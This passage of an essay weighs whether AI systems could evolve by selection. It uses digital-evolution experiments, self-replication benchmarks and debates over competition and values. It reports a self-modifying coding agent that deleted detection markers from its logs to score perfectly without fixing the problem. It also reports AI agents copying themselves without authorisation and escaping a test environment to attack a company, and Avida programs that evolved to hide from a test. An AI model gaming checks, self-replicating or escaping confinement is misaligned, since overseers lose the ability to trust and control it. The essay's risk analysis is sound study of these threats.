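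Müller and his colleagues think current research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system in which a coding agent rewrites its own program. The system keeps an archive of agents, picks one as a parent, has a language model produce a modified version and tests the result. Its developers report that its score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

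Boudry objects in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is still breeding, because human-made tests largely determine which agents have offspring and none of the agents reproduces outside the experiment. He is right about who controls reproduction, but breeders get what their test rewards, which may not be what they wanted. For example, the developers asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a software tool, and a program checked for this by looking for special markers in the agents' logs. One agent cheated by removing the markers, and got a perfect score without fixing the problem. The developers noticed because they had kept a record of every change.

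Evolving AI could also change much faster than living things. A blacksmith's children don't inherit their parent's strong arms, but a copy of an AI system can inherit everything the original has learned. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's press release on the paper, adds that such systems could improve by design instead of depending on lucky mutations. Both effects belong to the transmission term in the Price equation.

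Boudry and Friederich take similar facts as a sign that AI evolution is less Darwinian. Even if they are right, that need not be reassuring. Bacteria, for example, depart from textbook inheritance by passing genes to their neighbours, which helps antibiotic resistance spread.

### Digital organisms

Biologists have studied a contained version of the ecosystem scenario since the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra in 1990. Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that only copied itself, and released it in the memory of a simulated computer. Random changes altered some of the copies, and when the memory filled up, the system deleted mainly the oldest programs. Parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared, which had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' code instead. Then hosts appeared that resisted the parasites, followed by programs that exploited the parasites. One later program copied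 itself with only 22 instructions.

None of these programs was intelligent, which fits the claim by Müller and his colleagues that evolving AI could be dangerous well before it matches human abilities. Their biological example is the rabies virus, which has no brain but manipulates the behaviour of mammals. Ray had designed Tierra's programming language so that a program could often survive a random change, whereas most ordinary software would crash. So although Tierra shows what selection does with programs that can copy themselves and vary, it doesn't show how easily a modern AI system could become one.

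Avida, which researchers began developing in 1993, combines free evolution with breeding. Its programs copy themselves, but experimenters decide which calculations earn them extra processing time. Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues reported in 2003 that 23 of 50 populations evolved a complicated logical operation when simpler operations were also rewarded, but none of another 50 did when only the complicated one was rewarded. Experimenters can therefore greatly influence what evolves without controlling copying directly.

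They can also lose that influence. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues recount how Ofria tried to stop the programs in Avida from evolving to copy themselves faster. The system tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The programs got faster anyway, because the test environment had different inputs from the main one and mutants evolved that stopped copying when they received the test inputs.

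Ofria then made the test's inputs match those of the main environment. The next mutants randomly performed the tasks that sped up their copying on some occasions and not on others, so a few passed the test by luck. He finally succeeded by watching the programs in the main environment and removing any that copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

This bears on an objection that Boudry and Friederich consider, that an AI system might work out what its breeders want and pretend to be docile. They reply that a system would do this only if it were already selfish, so the objection assumes what it sets out to prove. If selfishness instead built up gradually over generations, they see no compelling reason why breeders would fail to notice it and select against it. Yet Ofria's programs had no motives, and something that worked like deception spread among them because the test removed every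 fast copier that didn't hide.

### How imperfect control can fail

Ofria's difficulty illustrates the 2026 paper's general claim that imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

Suppose that every copy of a self-copying program makes 50 new copies per round and then stops working, and that defenders delete 99% of the new ones. Each program leaves half a successor on average, so 1,000 programs dwindle to about one after ten rounds. If there is also a single variant that is harder to detect, and defenders delete only 97% of its copies, it leaves 1.5 successors on average. After ten rounds it has about 58 descendants, so almost all the surviving programs are resistant to the defence.

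But this result requires a resistant variant to exist. If the original 1,000 programs die out at this rate, they make about 100,000 copies first. If one copy in a million is a resistant variant, the defenders will probably never face one. Starting with 10 million programs, there would be a billion copies and about 1,000 resistant variants, of which about 30 would survive the first deletion. Imperfect control can therefore succeed if it starts early. Humanity eradicated smallpox without a perfect vaccine. The danger is greater with AI because a program that can redesign itself might find a way around the defence much more often than once in a million copies.

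Müller and his colleagues think that breeding AI systems will itself weaken human control over them. Farmers select cattle for milk and sheep for wool, traits that don't help an animal escape, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might help them escape. Boudry replies that decades of selection have made chess programs far better than any grandmaster and no harder to control. That shows that skill doesn't automatically bring a wish to escape, but a chess program's skill would be useless outside the game. A system that can write software and operate computers has skills that would help it copy itself, whether or not it wants anything.

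The authors also doubt that anyone has the control that breeding requires. Some developers publish the parameters of their models, which anyone can then copy and modify. Boudry quotes their view that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". He answers that thousands of independent breeders also produced the medieval varieties of crops, and that breeders with different tastes make it less likely that all AI systems will develop the same dangerous trait. This is a fair reply about selection, since hobbyists still choose among models. But it doesn't show how anyone could withdraw a bad variant. Ofria could remove a program only because he had access to all of them, and nobody can recall every copy of a published model.

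The authors therefore recommend that people keep the reproduction of AI systems under central control, which must be "absolute and complete" according to the press release. They also propose treating modified versions of a model as genetic material and changing selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage. Absolute control is very demanding, and whether anyone could maintain it forever is a separate question.

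### The exchange of July 2026

In July 2026, PNAS published Boudry's commentary *Domesticated, Not Feral*, which condensed his longer essay, together with a reply. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thought that Müller and his colleagues had exaggerated how close it was.

Boudry also argues that feral AI would not mean the end of the world. He thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose, and that they would be hard to eliminate. His closest comparison is the computer virus. A new virus may spread for a while, and some even alter their own code to avoid detection, but defenders catch up long before every computer is infected. This has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, and he expects well-behaved AI systems to help hunt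 down the feral ones.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because human programmers do most of the inventing. Boudry and Friederich themselves list most computer viruses as marginal cases of natural selection, since the viruses copy themselves without varying. The record shows that defenders can keep up with human attackers, but it is weaker evidence about programs that evolve on their own. Even if Boudry's rule about extinction holds, a parasite that spares its host species can still kill a great many of its members. He also acknowledges an exception to the rule, since early humans wiped out several large animal species. He replies that those animals were no match for human intelligence, whereas feral AI would face domesticated AI. His conclusion therefore depends on the defenders' systems being at least roughly as capable as the feral ones.

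A reader of the essay suggested another reason for hope. Feral dogs descend from animals that people bred for tameness, and they remain friendlier than wolves. Feral AI would also start with whatever docility its developers had given it. That might slow the change, but the protection would shrink with every generation in which docility was a disadvantage.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue mainly from precaution. They say that if some experts think society could collapse, governments should plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion rather than wait for certainty. They also argue that breeders will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find in advance. Ordinary testing has this problem even when systems don't evolve. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses,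 10,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing the failure.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that precaution can also do harm. He blames it for delaying nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which in his view led to many deaths. He agrees that breeders may not understand what happens inside an AI system, but points out that dog breeders knew nothing about genes for thousands of years. However, dog breeders could tolerate their mistakes because a bad litter is a local problem.

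Boudry's deepest objection, in the same essay, is that current models only appear to deceive, because they imitate people who do. Moths with markings that fool birds leave more offspring, so the genes for those markings spread. He argues that a language model gets no comparable benefit from a false statement, because its future doesn't depend on whether anyone believes it. This may be true of a single conversation, but developers keep and extend models that score well or attract users. If false answers help a model do either, deception makes the model more likely to be copied, though this link is weak and developers can break it by checking for deception.

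For all their disagreement, the two sides support the same immediate policy. Boudry endorses the proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

### Tests of self-replication

An ecosystem scenario can begin only if AI systems can copy themselves without help. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the skills this requires in *RepliBench* (April 2025), which covers obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's files, installing them on another machine and keeping the copy running. The best of five models had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of 20 in their hardest versions. If attempts are independent, a model needs only about a 7% chance of success on each to meet that standard.

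The institute found that success rates in controlled settings then rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. In late 2025 it still judged that models were unlikely to succeed in the real world. Both findings can be true because the tests cover skills separately, while a real attempt would need all of them. A system with a 60% chance at each of four necessary stages would complete all four about 13% of the time, and would then have to survive attempts to remove it.

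Other results came closer to the complete process. Pan and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could make a working, separate copy of themselves. Some used models small enough to run on a personal computer. Müller and colleagues cite this work as evidence that systems can replicate without being explicitly asked to. They also cite a 2026 study in which models copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. They note that these abilities did not evolve, but say that the abilities make a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible.

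Boudry's critics can also cite a recent incident, raised by a reader of *What Does AI Want?*, in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident is evidence against relying on confinement alone. But for an ecosystem to form, escaped copies would also have to keep running outside and meet Lewontin's conditions.

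Exact copies of a model's files would give selection little variation to act on, as with Yudkowsky's self-copying machines. But an agent can rewrite and pass on the instructions, memories and tools that surround a model, which might introduce variation.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS, therefore propose that regulators examine the whole system and not only the model. They would check for five properties:

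- the ability to copy itself or start new instances without human help;
- memories, instructions, tools or code that persist from one copy to the next;
- ways of producing variation, such as rewriting or merging programs;
- pressures that reward some variants over others, whether from tests, markets or attempts at removal;
- access to the outside world, through web browsers, cloud services or robots.

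Many current agents have some of these properties. The letter describes one that revises its own instructions, skills and memory during a continuous run and retains the changes, but a single agent is not a population. Rana and Singh would also require developers to record the descent of high-impact agents, so that someone could trace a dangerous trait and withdraw the systems that carry it. Ofria solved his problem in much the same way.

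### People and AI as one unit

Besides breeding AI or competing with it, people might become such close partners with it that selection would act on the two as a unit. Biologists call such a change an evolutionary transition in individuality. For example, the cells of plants and animals descend from microbes that once lived separately but came to reproduce together.

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) argues that people could bring about a similar transition fairly easily. The important condition is that children inherit AI from their parents along with their genes. Suppose everyone has an AI device that affects how well they do in life, and each child receives a device with a copy of the algorithms from a parent's device. Selection would then favour any combinations of person and device that led to more children.

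In the biological case, the partners began as separate organisms, whereas people make AI. This difference need not prevent a transition, because something a lineage makes could become part of a new evolutionary individual if parents reliably passed it on and the combination then varied and reproduced as a whole.

Current habits don't meet this condition. Parents and children usually replace their software with whatever version a company offers, so families don't pass down their AI. Even if they did, selection would act only as fast as human generations. If one type of pairing led to 10% more children, its share would rise from half to only about 72% in ten generations, or roughly 300 years. A company that updated its devices every year would have changed them 300 times by then. Selection on the pairs would have little influence on the AI unless the company stopped updating it or let each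 family's version develop separately.

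## Whether competition would change values, and whether what survives would be good

AI systems, firms and states can compete fiercely without their values changing. Competition changes values only if agents with some values leave more copies, or gain more power, than agents with others. Many writers assume that this must happen, and that agents who care only about their own growth will displace everyone who cares about anything else. Assadi traces the main argument against this assumption to Carl Shulman and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, made the argument in 2012, and Christiano developed it in 2013.

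### Compete now, choose later

Shulman imagined two civilisations that begin to settle an empty universe from neighbouring stars at about the same time. One wants to fill star systems with people who lead happy, interesting lives. The other only wants to spread. The first could keep pace with its rival by sending out the same self-copying probes, expanding at full speed until there is nothing left to claim, and only then building its happy societies. That way, it would not divert resources from expansion to happiness while the two are competing.

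Its probes would need some extra instructions, which would add almost nothing to the data already on board. Shulman suggested that they might slow the probes by one part in a trillion. By the time the rival had travelled 10 billion light-years, the first civilisation would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, which is less than the random differences that gaps between stars would cause. Even this lag would eventually matter in an endless universe, but in ours the expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race ends. The settlers at the front of Hanson's wave may therefore want very different things even if they all behave alike.

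*The Future of Darwinism* (Tomasik 2013) quotes Christiano's claim that evolution doesn't seem to favour self-interest. He argued that anyone who cares about the future has a reason to survive, gather resources and stop rivals from taking everything, whatever they want the resources for. He thought that power has mostly gone to those who liked it for its own sake because animals, including people, rarely work backwards from a distant goal. An agent that planned better could seek power just as hard for the sake of something else.

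Christiano expected competition to favour patience instead. Suppose one family's fortune grows by 5% a year because it reinvests everything, and another's grows by 3% because it spends more. If the two fortunes start equal, the first will be a thousand times as large after about 360 years. By the same logic, people who care mainly about their own near future would lose influence to people who care about the remote future, whose values Christiano thought were fairly good.

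Christiano's later essay *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) states a version for AI. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with the wrong goals could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use an analogous one to gain about as much "flexible influence", meaning resources they can later use however they choose.

If the argument is right, values aren't correlated with success, so competition makes them neither better nor worse. Patient agents who start with 5% of the power would end with about 5%. A patient group with a terrible goal would also keep its share, which should worry anyone who expects competition to correct mistakes.

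### What the argument assumes

The strategy requires an agent to understand that spending now will reduce its influence later, and then to wait, perhaps for billions of years. People might leave the planning to AI systems, but Wei Dai pointed out in a comment on Christiano's essay that an AI that defers to its users will also defer to their mistakes, which puts it at a disadvantage to an AI that pursues its own goals. Christiano shared part of this worry. He was particularly concerned that people might give their resources to an AI with the wrong goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

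Waiting also makes sense only if agents can keep what they have gathered. If a neighbour could seize a star system as soon as its owner stopped arming, the owner could never safely start to enjoy it. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, raises this problem for what he calls eudaemonic agents, those that remain conscious and keep doing things for their own sake. He expects more efficient agents to take more from them than they take back, by force or by influencing laws. But he doesn't think the eudaemonic agents would necessarily die out. In a general war, some of them might join the winning coalition, and if its members could make permanently binding commitments to each other, their allies could never turn on them.

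A third assumption is that agents are equally good at competing whatever their goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it. The philosopher Nick Land rejected the thesis in *Against Orthogonality* (2013), arguing that an intelligence devoted to improving itself will beat one that serves any other goal. But a patient agent with another goal has the same reason to improve itself. Wei Dai's doubt, that people may be unable to copy a rival AI's strategy because they can't understand it, is harder to answer.

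Finally, to survive, values must not slow a group's growth much during the race. Shulman's probes can wait until the end to act on theirs, as they could with a wish to fill the galaxy with happy people, but a group that wishes not to hurt anyone along the way has to act on that wish throughout. If such scruples made a group's growth factor 1% lower than everyone else's in every round, and the group started with half of the population, its share would be about 27% after 100 rounds and under 1% after 500. Much of ordinary morality consists of limits on how we may treat others now, so competition could remove it even if Shulman is right about goals that can wait. *The Convergent Path to the Stars* describes a series of races, most of them nearly winner-takes-all, and argues that they should narrow our expectations about the values of those who shape space-faring civilisations.

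### Patient altruists and patient fanatics

Tomasik finds it plausible that some altruism would survive, but expects it to remain a minority value. He thinks powerful agents will probably keep helping one another, because cooperation makes both sides more successful. Compassion for those who can offer nothing in return, such as animals, lacks this advantage. Much of it may be a by-product of human emotions that never adapted to modern conditions, and competition could eliminate those emotions.

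He also doubts that patience would help altruists much. Corporations and governments plan strategically too, and he can't see how caring about events a million years from now would help anyone displace them. If people learned to live for billions of years, egoists would care about the distant future as much as altruists do. He distrusts theoretical arguments for dramatic change, so he starts by guessing that the balance between selfish and altruistic forces will be roughly what it is among powerful people today.

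The most detailed examination of Christiano's reasoning is by Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*. It models the spread of values with the replicator equation:

**dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)**

Here xᵢ is group i's share of the population, fᵢ is the rate at which the group spreads, and f̄ is the average rate across the population. A group's share grows whenever it spreads faster than average.

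If altruists who care about the far future start at 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, against 1 for everyone else, they make up about 60% after ten steps. But people with fanatical beliefs can care about the far future too. Crawford adds a group of fanatics who start at only 0.2% and spread at a rate of 1.8. The altruists' share then rises to just over 20% before falling. On the same figures, the fanatics make up about 99% of the population by the twentieth step.

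Crawford doesn't predict this outcome, and finds it implausible that either group would always spread faster. Fanatics recruit well in frightened societies and have fewer qualms about violence, but altruists may reason better and find allies more easily. Nobody has a principled way to estimate how these advantages would balance out over centuries. The model does show that selecting for patience doesn't also select for kindness. Christiano's optimism about the future therefore depends on what patient people happen to want, which competition doesn't determine.

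### Would evolved agents come to want reproduction itself?

Robin Hanson goes further than Tomasik. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he predicts that our distant descendants will know that they simply value having more descendants, and he calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows. Evolution gave humans a mess of habits and desires that led to children in our ancestors' conditions. Hanson thinks that in varied and changing conditions, a creature would do better to represent the goal of reproduction directly and work out how to achieve it.

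He expects this whether descendants are biological or artificial, and under any form of government. If an autocrat decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those who won the autocrat's approval, and they would seek it as a means to more descendants. Selection applies to good deeds too. If someone builds a useful bridge but leaves fewer descendants or followers as a result, fewer people in later generations will be inclined to build bridges.

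Hanson and Christiano disagree less than they seem to. A patient altruist and a pure reproducer would behave the same way while competing to expand, so selection would favor neither. Their behavior would differ only once the altruist began spending its resources on its real goal. Its share would then shrink if rivals were still expanding, as Hanson predicts, but not if there were nothing left to expand into and it could defend what it had.

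The postponed goal would also have to survive until then. Competition would not protect it from accidental loss, because it has no effect on behaviour during the race. If each generation had a 0.1% chance of losing it, about 37% of lineages would still have it after 1,000 generations and under 1% after 5,000. Error-correcting copies like those Forethought describes might prevent this, so the outcome depends on whether agents can copy their values as faithfully as their data.

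The one way Hanson sees to avoid this is for a strong civilisation-wide government to stop evolution. He thinks such a civilisation would risk slow decay, and doesn't consider the result worth the drawbacks. In a note added to the post, he acknowledges that maximising reproduction might also serve other values under some conditions, but expects those conditions to be hard to maintain.

### Contraception as a test case

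Humans are the only species that can tell us what it wants, and most people don't want as many descendants as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this in *So aren’t humans “aligned” with natural selection after all?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sperm banks have to pay donors, even though donating is an easy way to have many children. Few tyrants have used their power to father thousands. People compete much harder for promotions and university places.

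In the essay, Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine that doctors could replace all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery that prevented every illness and left the child's personality unchanged. They expect that most parents would eventually accept, which would show that people like having children and families but don't care about propagating genes. They use the example to warn that an AI trained to be friendly might end up wanting things that resemble friendliness as little as sex with contraception resembles reproduction.

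This is good evidence that a mind can want something quite different from what selection favoured in its ancestors, but it doesn't show that the difference can last. Children without DNA would still inherit something from their parents, such as the new machinery or a way of life, and selection could act on that instead of on genes.

Bostrom calls the present an evolutionary disequilibrium. He expects that if technology and society stayed as they are, people would eventually evolve a direct desire to reproduce or an instinctive dislike of birth control. Culture might change faster, making beliefs that favour large families dominant. Tomasik notes that Catholicism, which prohibits contraception and encourages children, has over a billion members, while the Shakers, who forbade procreation, have almost none.

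A rough calculation shows how quickly fertility might recover. Suppose that women in some country have 1.6 children on average, with a variance of 1.5, and that daughters inherit a tenth of their mothers' difference from the average, through genes or upbringing. Since the trait under selection is the number of children itself, the covariance in the Price equation is simply the variance. With only a tenth passed on, average fertility rises in each generation by

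**0.1 × 1.5/1.6 ≈ 0.09 children.**

At that rate, fertility would take between five and six generations, or about 160 years, to rise from 1.6 to 2.1, roughly the level that keeps a population stable. A social trend that lowered fertility by 0.1 each generation would cancel the effect. If daughters' fertility didn't resemble their mothers' at all, selection would have no effect.

The record so far fits both an escape from selection and a delay. France's birth rate began to fall in the late eighteenth century, about eight generations ago, and large families have not returned. But cities, schooling and better contraception kept pushing fertility down throughout that period, and may have outweighed selection for large families. We would find out much sooner with digital minds. Bostrom notes that a population of uploads (human minds run as software) could double in days or less, because a copy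 needs no pregnancy or childhood. If even a few uploads wanted to multiply and nobody stopped them, any delay might last a few weeks, compared with two centuries so far in humans.

### Bostrom's two dystopias

If competition does change what our descendants value, the change might still be an improvement. Over billions of years life has gone from simple cells to creatures with language and reason, and in recent centuries people have become much healthier and richer. Bostrom calls the view that this record justifies trust in future evolution "Panglossian", after Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who believed he lived in the best of all possible worlds.

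Bostrom objects that our successful record may owe a lot to luck, and that we would see such a record in any case. If life died out before producing intelligent observers on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, all the observers would still live on the other 0.1% and look back on an unbroken rise. He also argues that even if the rise of intelligence was nearly inevitable, whatever drove it may favour something else in future. He describes two ways life could keep growing more complex and productive while everything we value disappeared.

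In the first, uploads begin to outsource parts of their thinking. One stops doing arithmetic because a specialised module does it better, then uses another module to find the right words, and finally one to make its personal decisions. Uploads that prefer to do their own thinking are less efficient and gradually lose ground. The result might be an immensely sophisticated economy in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom stresses that this would be a loss because the wealth would benefit no one, not because silicon had replaced flesh.

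In his other scenario, workers stay conscious but have nothing to enjoy. Our dispositions towards humour, friendship, music and sport helped our ancestors to reproduce, but future competition might reward only endless repetitive work that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Competition might preserve some of what we value, because wasteful displays can show an individual's quality. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is fit enough to carry it, and perhaps art and wit show something similar about people. Bostrom doubts that this would protect what we value. Many such displays serve to attract mates, which digital minds may not need. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would get better information than a poem provides, using fewer resources. And some displays, such as gang violence or chiefs competing by destroying property in public, are worth little in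 themselves.

Bostrom also does not expect markets to save conscious life just because many people would pay for its survival. If a million people want conscious beings to exist in the distant future, each may spend their money on something else because a single contribution would barely matter.

Bostrom says we have no strong reason to think that evolution would lead to either scenario by default, or to think that it wouldn't. The first scenario depends on whether unconscious modules could do everything a conscious mind does, which nobody knows. It also shows a limit to Shulman's strategy, because an agent can postpone its enjoyment of life, but one that gives up consciousness to compete needs a reliable way to regain it.

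### Huxley against the cosmic process

In his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, the biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, argued that a society becomes more ethical by combating what he called the cosmic process, including the struggle for existence. He disagreed with contemporaries who thought society should imitate that struggle because it had produced everything higher in nature. In his view, ethics requires people to restrain the self-assertion that the struggle rewards, and it aims to make as many people as possible fit to survive.

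He blamed part of the confusion on the word "fittest", which sounds like "best". If the northern hemisphere cooled again, he wrote, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic organisms. He accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but argued that immoral ones had too, so the thief follows nature as much as the philanthropist does. He thought evolution might explain how people came to have both kinds of feeling, but that it gave no reason to prefer one to the other.

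In an essay he added in 1894, Huxley compares ethics to gardening. A gardener keeps out weeds and frost, which lets plants flourish that would die in the wild, but the garden lasts only as long as the work continues. Huxley thought a human colony run this way would also face a threat from inside, because its well-fed people would multiply until the struggle for existence returned. Bostrom has a similar worry about uploads.

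The philosopher John Dewey objected to Huxley in 1898 that gardeners are part of nature too, and that they only use some natural forces to control others. Huxley had already conceded that, strictly speaking, the ethical process belongs to evolution as a whole. This concession barely weakens his argument, because people still have to choose which natural forces to support. In *Darwin's challenges and the future of human society*, the biologist Alexander (2014) likewise wants people to learn how their genes have influenced them and then decide for themselves how far to follow that influence.

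### Do successful competitors deserve to win?

In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, a 2025 episode of The Trajectory's interview series on what kind of intelligence would deserve to follow humanity, Hanson applies his worry about cultural drift to the choice of a successor. He argues that anyone choosing a successor should ask whether it could last, because beings with admirable values who can't sustain themselves will not do much good for long.

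Accelerationism is the view that people should speed up technological and economic change. Many accelerationists expect humans to benefit, but some don't insist on that. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), an early statement of "effective accelerationism", recommends following the "will of the universe", which it identifies with a physical tendency towards civilisations that are better at finding and using energy. It also disclaims any particular allegiance to biological life. On such a view, if machines spread further and use more energy than we do, we should welcome the process that replaces us.

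Two arguments support this position. Earlier generations would have hated many of the values people now hold, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if moral change ought to stop with us. Selection also produced the feelings we use to judge it. One reader of Hanson's *On Evolved Values* replied that natural selection gave us the instincts we like as well as the ones we don't, and so found the prediction less gloomy than Hanson did.

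But where a value came from doesn't settle whether it is right. If selection produced both kindness and cruelty, being a product of selection doesn't make something good. Our values may be mistaken, but that doesn't mean whatever replaces them will be better. Bostrom asks readers to imagine a plague that kills every mammal. The pathogens would have proved fitter, and nobody would call the result good. An accelerationist could answer that a plague is simple and wastes most of the energy around it, whereas an advanced machine civilisation would be neither simple nor wasteful. But an accelerationist who says this has given up the claim that survival is enough, and needs to defend complexity or the use of energy as a standard of value.

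Fitness also depends on rules that people can change. Bostrom objects to describing laws that protect eudaemonic agents as help for the weak, because the way a society works partly determines who counts as strong. A firm that dumps poison in a river may be the fittest in its industry until someone fines it. The fine can make the firm lose without changing what it deserves, so its earlier success doesn't seem to show that it deserved to win.

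A more moderate claim is that fitness and goodness tend to coincide. Cooperation, knowledge and health all help a society compete, and most people value them. Assadi accepts that fitness and goodness may be related, but finds it strange to assume without further argument that they match perfectly.

How good the survivors of competition would be depends on how strongly fitness correlates with goodness. Suppose there are 1,000 possible successors to humanity, that fitness and goodness each follow a bell curve among them, and that the fittest one survives. The best of them would typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average in goodness. If the correlation were 0.5, the fittest would typically be about 1.6 standard deviations above average, half as far as the best. If the correlation were −0.2, the fittest would typically be worse than average. Nobody knows the true correlation, and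 Bostrom's scenarios suggest that it could change sign as technology changes.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares a mostly great future to flight. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers aimed to build them. The essay argues that people might likewise aim for a great future and reach it, even if it is a small target. Wings also evolved more than once, because flying helped animals to reproduce. Selection can hit a small target only when hitting it helps something to multiply, so anyone who believes that competition brings progress has to show that being good helps something to multiply.

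### Value erosion

Assadi counts value erosion, a term Allan Dafoe coined, as an existential catastrophe if the future falls drastically short of what was possible, even if that future is better than nothing. The gap could be very wide because a civilisation spread through space might support an enormous number of good lives. Assadi notes that writers disagree about how good an evolutionary future would be.

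It might seem to follow that people should try to stop it. Assadi measures how much they could achieve as follows:

**Tractability = P(value erosion) − P(value erosion, given the best reasonable effort)**

He suspects the difference is small. The people most worried about value erosion tend to believe that competition, rather than decisions, shapes history. If they are right, their own decisions probably won't stop value erosion either. This reasoning is strongest at the extreme, where someone who thinks competition is nearly all-powerful might expect an effort to lower the chance of value erosion from 95% to 94%. Someone who gives human choices more weight might start at 40% and hope to reach 30%, and so have more reason to act despite being less worried.

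Efforts to stop value erosion could also make other dangers worse. World government, the most obvious of Assadi's three ways to hold back competition, would increase the risk of worldwide tyranny. Assadi quotes Bryan Caplan's warning that such a regime could be unusually stable, partly because its rulers could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone.

A campaign for world government could easily do more harm than good, for example by cutting the chance of value erosion by two percentage points but adding three points to the chance of an equally bad tyranny. Even a successful campaign might bring less than its supporters hoped. Tomasik, whose main concern is suffering, would on the whole prefer a future without Darwinian competition, but he points out that its inhabitants might still run simulations of evolving life or create minds that learn through pain.

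Assadi concludes that people should think very carefully before trying to create a world government, and suggests that agreements among many states may be more promising. Such agreements would leave separate countries in place, so people living under a bad government could still see a better one abroad.

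## Whether correction would come in time, and for whom

Even if competition favours better ways of living over worse ones, the correction would have to come before the damage became irreversible, and somebody would have to be left to benefit from it.

### How long selection takes

Imagine a better variant that starts with 1% of a population. In each generation, the ratio of its carriers to everyone else grows by a fraction s. To reach 99%, that ratio has to rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a 9,801-fold increase. If s is small, this takes about

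**(2/s) · ln 99 generations,**

where ln 99, the natural logarithm of 99, is about 4.6. With an advantage of 1% (s = 0.01), the change takes about 919 generations. That is some 23,000 years for people, if a generation lasts 25 years, but only two and a half years for programs that make a new generation of copies every day.

| Advantage per generation | Generations | Time for people | Time for programs copied daily |
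|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,190 | 230,000 years | 25 years |
| 1% | 919 | 23,000 years | 2.5 years |
| 5% | 184 | 4,600 years | 6 months |

A variant that began at one in 10,000 instead of one in 100 would take only about 50% longer to spread. But it has to arise first, and chance matters a great deal while it has few carriers. In standard genetic models, a variant with a 1% advantage that starts with a single carrier has only about a 2% chance of escaping early extinction.

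Selection on human societies can go faster if the advantage is very large, but then the losers usually fare terribly. For a better variant to take over within a century, or four generations, its numbers relative to the rest would have to grow about tenfold every generation. Higher birth rates alone could hardly achieve that, so most people with the worse variant would have to die or leave no children. People can also change their minds, which is quicker and kinder, but that is learning rather than selection, and it requires evidence they accept. Even the fast-growing Amish would need nearly three centuries to replace modern culture by Hanson's figures, whereas AI developers replace their models within months.

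If AI systems do come to evolve, selection among them could be very fast. If programs are copied daily and a regulator first notices a trait with a 1% advantage when a tenth of them carry it, nine-tenths will carry it about 14 months later. This speed would help people only if the trait were also good for them. A harmful trait with the same advantage would spread just as quickly.

### The Xhosa cattle-killing

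The Xhosa kingdom, in what is now South Africa's Eastern Cape, shows that correction can come too late for most of the people who need it. By 1856 the Xhosa had resisted colonial expansion for nearly eighty years. In their most recent war, British troops had burned their crops and seized their cattle. Lungsickness, a cattle disease, then arrived on a ship carrying Friesian bulls and killed about 100,000 Xhosa cattle. One chief lost 2,400 of his 2,500.

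In April 1856 a teenage girl named Nongqawuse said she had met two men who had died long ago. She said they had told her that the dead would rise and healthy new herds would appear if the people stopped planting crops and killed all their cattle, which witchcraft had tainted. The Xhosa king, Sarhili, supported the order. According to *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1987), about 85% of Xhosa men obeyed over the next thirteen months. They killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved to death. At least another 40,000 left home to look for food, and the Cape government gave away almost all the remaining Xhosa land.

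Peires argues that the prophecy made sense to people at the time. Slaughtering a herd before the disease could spoil it was already common. Sacrifice was a familiar response to misfortune, and missionaries had been teaching for decades that the dead would rise.

Nongqawuse's prophecy failed in August 1856 and again in November, January and February before the movement collapsed in May 1857. Each time, she and her uncle blamed the people who had kept their cattle, saying the new herds would not come until the old ones were gone. Each failure gave believers a reason to kill more animals and to threaten those who refused. The prophecy could be fully tested only when the last cow was dead, and by then the result could save nobody. One chief, Feni, opposed the killing for almost a year but joined it in April 1857, after four failures, when lungsickness reached his own herd.

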